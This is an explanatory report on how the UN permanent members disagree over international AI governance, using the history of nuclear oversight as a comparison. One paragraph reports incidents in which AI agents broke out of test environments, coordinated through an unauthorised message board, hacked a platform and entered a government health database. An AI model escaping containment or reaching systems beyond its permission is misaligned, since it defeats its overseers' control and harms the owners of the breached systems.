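# Great-power disagreement over international AI governance and the prospects for a treaty or agency

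## What is the disagreement about, and which institutions does it involve?

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) disagree about whether and how states should govern artificial intelligence together. On 23 September 2026, France raised the subject of the most advanced AI systems at the Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

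Diplomats use the term frontier AI for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those models change, so a rule that names today's soon becomes outdated. Developers train and run the models on compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, which is the part of the business outsiders can most easily see and count. Frontier AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In one speech to the Council, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described a company discovery that might serve gene therapy and the danger that someone will use AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

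### Three questions in dispute

The disagreement over AI governance involves three separate questions: whether AI needs international rules at all, who should write them, and whether they should bind states and include a way to check compliance. Several governments agree on one of these questions and disagree on another.

Supporters of international rules argue that AI's dangers cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, and named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over the systems. American officials doubt that new rules are needed even at home. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) noted that President Trump has argued that the United States can do without new AI-specific regulation,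 whereas China already has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. A country's domestic rules are an imperfect guide to its position on international ones, since it can regulate heavily at home and still refuse foreign inspectors. Washington does not refuse every agreement, either. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, counted a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents among that September's developments.

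The UN, where every member has a say, could write the rules for AI. So could a coalition of chosen states, for its own members, or the two leading AI powers between themselves. If nobody negotiates anything, the companies whose products everyone uses will in effect decide. The United States has leaned towards letting its own technology set the standard. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an American executive order on AI exports that aims to get US technologies, standards and governance models adopted together worldwide. A foreign health ministry that runs on American chips, cloud services and models takes on the technical choices built into them, without any treaty.

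Some people who build the models are uneasy with that. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Developing countries worry that others will write the rules and keep the technology. The Stimson Center, another Washington institute, reported that the fear of being left behind came up repeatedly in the Council's AI debate in September 2025.

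States also disagree about how strong the rules should be. A declaration is the weakest instrument. The Department of Justice Canada defines it as a generally non-binding written text that sets out international principles and may carry political or moral force. States that endorse a non-binding declaration break no law if they later ignore it. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, even if it is called a "convention" or "protocol". An agency is an organisation with its own staff, budget and task. States usually set one up by treaty, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

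Verification means the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and it is separate from legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its parties but has no inspectorate, while a company could let outsiders test its models under a voluntary arrangement. Amodei's proposals to the Council included narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also asked for common testing standards, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security. A state could easily join the notification system without agreeing to verification.

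Governments can answer these questions separately, so the five permanent members do not fall into two camps. The Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) recorded all five positions at the September meeting. France urged states to write common rules within the UN and to strengthen oversight. Russia wanted humans to keep control of AI too, but held that each state should decide on such controls for itself, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia is therefore close to the United States on national control, but the United States puts little emphasis on consensus among governments. Britain is even harder to place. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used the same week at the UN to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and to promote, through the G20 group of large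 economies, global AI rules that Trump rejects.

### How the UN can act

The UN bodies that matter most here are the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council can bind every member state, but any permanent member can veto its resolutions. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can mostly only make recommendations.

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten others, which the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five to vote yes, but in practice only a vote against counts as a veto. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text can still pass with nine votes, as the United Nations'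 *voting system* page explains.

Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Putting a subject on the agenda is procedural, so nine members can hold a debate on AI even if a permanent member objects. They cannot create a binding obligation, however, if that member vetoes it.

When the Council does reach a decision, Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry it out. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose economic sanctions, have states cut communications, or use armed force. These powers matter for AI because the Charter otherwise bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and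 a government could claim that a private data centre on its own soil is such a matter. The rule exempts enforcement under Chapter VII, so a finding under Article 39 would remove that defence.

Nobody has settled whether an AI model, or an accident involving one, could amount to a threat to the peace. France argued in September that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring the subject within the Security Council's remit. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the meeting, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the points the Council has left underdeveloped. According to the paper, a dedicated Council body for AI would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have, and the realistic course is to make better use of existing tools, such as recurring briefings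 and expert monitoring. UN members also disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, as the Stimson Center noted when discussing a cautious statement on AI that four Council members issued in December 2025.

A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not when the Council votes on enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement measures aimed at itself or at a company on its territory. Critics have long complained about the veto, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* cites some who point to the Security Council's paralysis over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

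The UN has 193 member states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. Ordinary resolutions need a majority of the members present and voting, while budget questions and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but it can only recommend action to states, and it must refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Security Council. While the Security Council is exercising its functions over a dispute or situation, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Security Council asks.

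The General Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own organisation. It can create subsidiary bodies, as it did in August 2025 with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI. It also approves the budget and sets each member's share, so a great power may have to help pay for a new UN body it voted against.

States can also make law among themselves by treaty, inside or outside the UN. Usually a government first signs the text, and the state later ratifies it through its own constitutional procedure. Until it ratifies, the state is ordinarily not bound by the treaty's main obligations. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", and under Articles 34 and 35 a treaty gives it no obligations unless it expressly accepts them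 in writing.

### One proposal along each route

Suppose 150 states want an international agency to inspect large data centres and test frontier AI models before release, but one permanent member of the UN Security Council opposes it.

Its supporters might begin with the Security Council, because only the Council could oblige every state to admit the inspectors. They would draft a resolution that finds a threat to the peace, sets up the agency as a subsidiary body and requires all members to cooperate. Only the Council's fifteen members vote, so support from 150 states carries no formal weight at this stage. If fourteen members vote in favour and a permanent member votes against, the resolution fails. If that permanent member abstains instead, the resolution passes and binds it along with everyone else. A permanent member with serious objections therefore has good reason to use its veto.

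In the General Assembly the same proposal wins comfortably. Two-thirds of the 193 members is 129 votes, so 150 are enough even if the other 43 all vote no. The Assembly could set up an office, fund it from the UN budget and appoint experts to it, but it could not give them a right to enter data centres. The resolution would only recommend that states open their data centres, and the opponent could lawfully decline. So could any of the 150 that changed its mind, because voting for a recommendation does not make it binding. The new body could study and publish, but it could visit only where a government invited it.

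The 150 states would negotiate a treaty that founds the agency and defines its powers. The treaty would give inspectors a legal right of entry, but only in states that ratified it. Ratification takes time, and some governments that favoured the idea at the UN might never complete it. The permanent member would not join, so its data centres would stay closed to inspectors.

A veto in the UN Security Council has the same effect whichever of the five permanent members casts it, but under a treaty it matters a great deal which country objects. Reuters describes the United States and China as the two leading powers in AI development, and an agency without access to one of them would miss much of what it was founded to inspect. It would miss less if Britain or Russia stayed out.

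### Civilian and military AI

The UN has so far handled military AI separately from other AI issues. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, and it has since set up recurring processes on it. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were established through a separate process in August 2025. Cybersecurity also has its own permanent UN mechanism, even though AI can now find and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

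The Security Council and the General Assembly covered different parts of the subject when they met on AI on consecutive days in September 2025. The Council's debate included military uses. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that the Assembly's meeting the next day, which opened the Global Dialogue, excluded military uses and dealt with social, economic and scientific effects. The UN Charter gives both bodies a role in arms regulation. Article 11 lets the Assembly consider principles for disarmament and arms regulation, and Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate arms.

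The split between civilian and military AI is practical because governments are much more willing to discuss hospital software and school chatbots among 193 delegations than to discuss targeting systems. But the same frontier model can help a biologist, a criminal or an army, and the same chips can run all three kinds of work. An agency with a purely civilian mandate could not enter any data centre that its owner declared to be military.

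## How did rival powers come to cooperate on nuclear oversight?

The International Atomic Energy Agency works under much the same limit. Its inspectors track civilian nuclear material, mostly in states without nuclear weapons, and have no right to enter the weapons plants of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Governments began in 1946 with a far more ambitious plan, which failed, and took about twenty-five years to arrive at the present arrangement.

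### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out how states could confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). Ownership would make inspection easier because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant. Inspectors who found one in national hands could establish a violation without working out what its owner intended.

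The two sides could not agree on who would disarm first. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with states banning the bomb and destroying their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the American plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have given the United States valuable intelligence before it gave anything up. Henry Wallace, then US commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union held two cards, secrecy about its scientific progress and secrecy about its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

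The public dispute was over the veto. Baruch told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". On 30 December, ten members of the Commission, including every permanent member except the Soviet Union, approved a report based on Baruch's principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, New York Herald Tribune, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over sanctions. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

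Baruch's critics thought the veto was not worth fighting over, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which the other powers could make whatever the Security Council did.

Inspection was a deeper problem. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center). But inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have shown it what the closed Soviet state was hiding. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and some use it to explain why arms control is rare.

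Neither government wanted agreement badly enough to get past these obstacles. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. OSTI's *International control*, by the US Energy Department's history office, explains that Washington also relied on the bomb to deter Soviet forces in Europe while it sent its own soldiers home. It describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. That seems right, since a compromise on the veto would not have settled who should disarm first.

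### An agency with modest powers

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, much earlier than most American planners had expected, and Britain followed in 1952. Proposals for oversight could no longer aim to keep the technology within one country. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 into the thousands during the 1950s.

Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, asked for much less than Baruch had. He proposed to the General Assembly that the governments principally involved contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, as far as prudence allowed. No state would first have to surrender its weapons or open its territory. David Fischer, a long-serving official and historian of the Agency, recalled in *Looking back* that the plan was still meant to promote disarmament, because the donations would shrink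 both superpowers' stocks until neither could deliver a surprise knock-out blow. When the Agency started work in 1957, he wrote, it had no prospect of soon carrying out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind.

This left an organisation to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for military purposes. Seventy states signed its founding treaty in October 1956. The list in Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, includes all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, although "China" meant the government in Taipei. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the Agency applies safeguards only to its own projects and where states ask for them. A country that built a reactor without the Agency's help therefore did not have to accept inspections.

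The Statute divides authority in a way that Gromyko could have accepted in 1946. The Agency's Board of Governors decides by majority or two-thirds vote, and no state has a veto. The most technically advanced members get seats by designation, so the nuclear powers are always on the Board. If inspectors find a breach, the Board reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Agency can itself withdraw assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but economic sanctions or force require a Security Council decision, which any permanent member can veto.

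The founders also made sure that the Agency could not start without great powers. Article XXI required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five states: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ratification dates in the United Nations treaty series show that eighteen states had ratified by 19 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five among them. The Agency therefore had to wait until 29 July, when the other four all ratified. Because any three of the five were enough, no single one could block the Agency, and the four Western states could have founded it without the Soviet Union.

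### From the Cuban crisis to matching drafts

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war over the next thirteen days. The following summer they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Together with Britain, they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left underground tests legal, largely because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

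France and China refused to sign the test ban. Both still needed tests, since France had exploded its first device only in 1960 and China would not do so until 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Washington and Moscow saw this spread as a shared problem, unlike the size of their own arsenals.

Ireland began campaigning at the UN for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously backed its proposal in 1961. The Cuban crisis came a year later and the treaty took another six years, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation for the treaty. Much of the delay was over West Germany. Washington was considering a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, and Moscow would sign nothing that might give West Germans a share in controlling nuclear weapons. The Johnson administration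 dropped the fleet plan by late 1966. Negotiators then agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, while still letting the United States keep its own weapons on allied soil.

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva each tabled an identical draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the article on inspections left blank. Western European states already had a common nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want the Agency to replace it. The superpowers completed the article in January 1968 by allowing states to make safeguards agreements with the Agency individually or as a group. States without nuclear weapons also won changes, including firmer language on access to peaceful nuclear technology and a duty to negotiate on disarmament. In June the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for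 signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force in March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

### The bargain and its inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that definition. They are also the permanent members of the Security Council, but the treaty does not link the two statuses. When it opened for signature in 1968, the People's Republic of China had the bomb, while the Republic of China, based in Taiwan, held China's Council seat.

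Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other party promises not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on its peaceful nuclear work. In return, all parties may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and should share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. All parties, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for this and creates no inspectorate to check it. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

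The Agency's members turned the inspection duty into a standard text, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Board approved in 1971. A state first declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Plant operators then keep accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors audit the accounts, take measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They must detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, early enough for other governments to react. The Agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

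Industrial states such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would take commercial secrets, or that inspection would put their firms at a disadvantage against American ones. President Johnson had tried to address these concerns in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the Agency. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar voluntary offers. These states choose which facilities to list, can remove them later, and exclude their weapons work. The duty to accept inspection therefore falls almost entirely on states without nuclear weapons.

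The standard agreement also confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a weapons programme partly at sites they had been visiting. The Agency responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, though states can decline to sign it.

### Did the permanent members ever cooperate?

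Only three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its founding is not a precedent for all five cooperating on AI. France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty, although it said it would behave as if it had joined. The government in Beijing, which held no UN seat until October 1971, denounced the treaty as a device of the two superpowers and did not join the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1984. China and France both acceded to the treaty in 1992, twenty-four years after it opened for signature and after the Cold War had ended.

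While still outside the treaty, France agreed in the 1970s to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium, but dropped the deal under American pressure. China, the other holdout, gave Pakistan's weapons programme substantial help. The treaty was still workable because there were only two holdouts and neither wanted nuclear weapons to spread everywhere. They also had nothing to give up by joining, since both already qualified under the treaty's cutoff date as two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

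Scholars disagree about what the superpowers wanted. William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear politics, has described the treaty order as a cooperative project in which states restrained themselves for common survival. The historian Shane Maddock, by contrast, sees an American quest for atomic supremacy in his book *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010). Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that Washington and Moscow colluded. In their account, both powers stood to lose influence if more states got the bomb, so each had reason to restrain other states as long as its rival did the same.

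The unequal inspections and the missing disarmament deadline fit the collusion argument well. The argument explains less well why Ireland, which had no arsenal to protect, started the campaign, or why so many weaker states voted for the treaty. Many of those states were willing to accept an unfair rule to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb. The superpowers' motives are also hard to tell apart, because fear of nuclear war and a desire to keep their privileges would both have led them to try to keep the number of nuclear states small. Either way, neither superpower had to give up its own arsenal.

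### What the Security Council added

The Security Council first supported the treaty in June 1968 with Resolution 255, which recognised that a nuclear attack on a state without nuclear weapons would call for immediate action by the Council, above all by its nuclear-armed permanent members. The resolution passed with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including France's. The promise was weak because the attacker might well be a permanent member with a veto.

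In early 2004 the world learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a private network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains governments and did little to stop smugglers. That April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It obliges every UN member, including those outside the treaty, to withhold support from private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also criminalize such efforts, guard and account for sensitive materials, and control their export.

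Some governments objected that Resolution 1540 let the fifteen members of the Security Council legislate for the whole world. The five permanent members had settled much of the text among themselves before the others saw it. The resolution is still the clearest case of all five imposing a general rule about dangerous technology. It also required little of them, because the committee that collects national reports has no inspectors and most of the new work fell on governments with weaker controls.

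The permanent members also agreed to punish particular states. Between 2006 and 2017 the Council repeatedly and unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and then tested a bomb. It also sanctioned Iran from 2006, after the Agency's Board reported Iran for breaking its safeguards agreement. In 2015 the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union reached a deal with Iran that lifted most of the sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear program and close inspection.

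Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore sanctions if Iran cheated on the nuclear deal. The negotiators therefore wrote Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, so that the old sanctions would return thirty days after a party complained unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

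### How cooperation has decayed

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating that trade. The sanctions remain legally in force, since lifting them would need a vote that the United States could veto. Later that year the United States and ten other governments set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

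France, Britain and Germany tested the reversed veto in the Iran resolution in August 2025, when they triggered its thirty-day clock. In September the Council failed to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and then rejected a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the arrangement. The Western members hold that the sanctions returned at the end of that month. Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to trigger the clause, and do not recognise the result. The drafting worked as designed, but it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void, and the permanent members now disagree about whether a binding Council decision exists.

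Arms control between the two largest nuclear powers has fared no better. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

In May 2026 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended a four-week review conference in New York without an agreed final document. It was the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek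 nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward, and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The Russian foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, RIA Novosti reported in *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

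Observers disagree about how broad the divisions behind the result were. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Viet's account supports Khotcholava's view, since he said delegates had difficulties with more than one section.

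The conference's failure to agree on a document is still weak evidence that the treaty is failing. The conference works by consensus, so one delegation out of 130 can block a document, and the parties restated their general support for the treaty throughout. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm. The Agency's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but other governments have now seen a nuclear-armed state bomb facilities that were under inspection, and they will consider that when deciding how much to show inspectors.

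### Conditions that made cooperation possible

Several changes between 1946 and the early 1970s made oversight acceptable to Washington and Moscow, and some choices by the founders of the nuclear system also helped. Each raises a question about AI.

- Neither leading rival expected to win the race. In 1946 the United States counted on years of monopoly. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so a larger arsenal bought little. Do Washington and Beijing believe that a lead in AI could be decisive? Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being worth having.
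- Leaders had seen the danger. They had the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later the Cuban crisis, to think about. Has AI caused, or nearly caused, anything that rival governments understand in the same way?
- The two rivals had a common interest in stopping third parties. Do the United States and China both fear the spread of frontier AI to others more than they value arming their friends with it?
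- Inspectors had something physical to count. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make. Is there an equivalent for AI? Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes advanced chips, and notes that many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies.
- Inspection spared the secrets of the strongest. The superpowers agreed to a system that looked mainly at other countries. Would an AI agreement be worth having if it did the same, given that the most capable models are American and Chinese?
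- States that abstained got something for it, namely reactors, training and some assurance about their neighbours. What would a country receive for giving up frontier AI or accepting inspectors?
- Governments controlled the technology. The states that signed the treaty owned the bombs and the plants that made them. Can a government today make commitments on behalf of the private companies that build frontier AI, and keep them?
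- The founders did not wait for everyone. Three permanent members launched the treaty, and the Agency needed only three states from a list of five. Which countries would an AI agreement need on its first day?
- The great powers kept their veto over punishment. Baruch tried to remove it and failed, while the Agency's founders left it alone. Would an AI agreement be of use if the Security Council could not enforce it against a permanent member?

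## What does each permanent member say it wants?

World leaders gave 194 speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, and 128 of them mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Most of these speeches are too general to compare. The Security Council's meetings on AI are a better record because the five permanent members speak there on the same agenda and in front of one another.

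A speech commits a government to very little, and diplomats choose their words partly to please countries whose votes they want. But foreign ministries vet speeches carefully, so a changed phrase often reflects a decision. All five permanent members have changed some phrases since 2023, and the United States has changed the most.

### The Security Council's meetings on AI

Britain called the first meeting in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. The United States presided over another in December 2024, South Korea in September 2025 and France on 23 September 2026. On 24 November 2026 the Council debated how to resolve conflicts at a time of rapid technological change, and Secretary-General António Guterres spoke mainly about AI.

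The experts who briefed the Council grew more alarmed over these years. In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told members that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. He wanted governments not to hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024, official record). In September 2025 Bengio warned that scientists did not know how to make advanced AI follow instructions reliably, and that states which distrust each other would need agreements they could verify, as with nuclear weapons (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, machine transcript).

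By September 2026, AI companies were themselves warning the Security Council about AI. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and Altman said that people could lose control of the future to it (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). The UN's Scientific Panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

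These incidents have come closer than anything else to alarming all the permanent members about AI. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, but they took opposite positions on France's case for Council involvement, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

### The United States

The American speech to the Security Council in 2023 was largely about rights. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the deputy ambassador, said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people, which listeners could easily apply to China.

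Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, went much further in December 2024. He listed what the Biden administration had already arranged, including safety pledges from American companies, a code of conduct for developers through the Group of Seven, a network of government AI safety institutes, and guidelines for military AI that nearly 60 governments had accepted. He argued that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and would have to adapt to AI. He wanted its members to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He gave no date for enforcement and proposed no text, but he was suggesting that the Council's strongest powers, which are for enforcement, might one day apply to AI.

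Nine months later the Trump administration sent Kratsios, who took the opposite view. Published versions of his best-known sentence differ by one word. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press summary, quotes him as rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association gives the phrase as "centralized control and global governance". If he said "and", he was refusing global governance altogether, but if he said "in", he could still accept a looser kind. His speech to the Council in September 2026 fits the second version better. He said fears about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

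The American argument is partly about innovation, which Kratsios fears broad regulation will stifle. He also argued that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". This second argument is stronger, because an international body that could license or forbid frontier models would itself hold enormous power, and governments that censor their own citizens would help to run it. Democracies might end up bargaining with those governments over what a model may tell its users. The argument is much weaker against modest measures such as a common form for reporting AI accidents, which would centralise hardly anything.

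In 2025 Kratsios dismissed concerns about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. A year later the heads of two leading American AI companies told the same Council that existential risks are real. Their statements make it harder for Washington to present the worry as foreign or anti-American, though they don't prove that the risks are real, and a company can have commercial reasons for wanting rules.

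The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring opinion piece first published in The National Interest, took Kratsios's speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy and that the United States would always lead the world in AI. A government that expects a permanent lead has little reason to limit itself in exchange for limits on others. American officials had similar expectations about the atomic bomb in 1946, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

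Kratsios took a friendlier tone in September 2026, offering allies and partners a share in the benefits of American AI. He did not object to discussing AI, only to dialogue, "in this forum and in others", that drifted towards global governance. American delegates can therefore attend UN discussions of AI without contradicting the policy, as long as nobody proposes turning those discussions into an institution.

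President Trump's remarks are harder to reconcile with one another. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, one day before Kratsios addressed the Council, he promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, and hoped that the UN could play a constructive part. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

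Trump seems open to limits that the United States chooses or trades with a particular rival, but hostile to rules that a standing body could apply to the country. This is one way to reconcile these statements, though it is inferred from a few short remarks, and his wording on any given day may not be strong evidence of his position. It does fit Kratsios's speeches, and it leaves room for narrow deals with China, such as the one on AI incidents.

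### China

China has asked for a larger UN role at every meeting. In July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles and compared unregulated AI to a runaway horse. He also accused certain developed countries of building exclusive clubs to keep their technological dominance.

That October President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which remains the basis of China's position. In it, China asked states to respect one another's sovereignty, give every country an equal right to develop and use AI, and stop forming exclusive groups or obstructing other countries' access. China also supported discussions within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, later told the Council that the initiative covered development, security and governance. Access to the technology matters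 at least as much in the initiative as safety does.

Fu told the Council in December 2024 that AI was not "a cake to be divided among a small group of people" and that a handful of countries should not decide how the world governs it. He objected to "small enclaves with high walls", a play on the Biden administration's description of its export controls as a small yard with a high fence. Those controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. When Chinese diplomats ask for equal access, they are therefore speaking for poorer countries that cannot afford frontier AI and also for China itself, a rich and capable country that Washington is trying to slow down.

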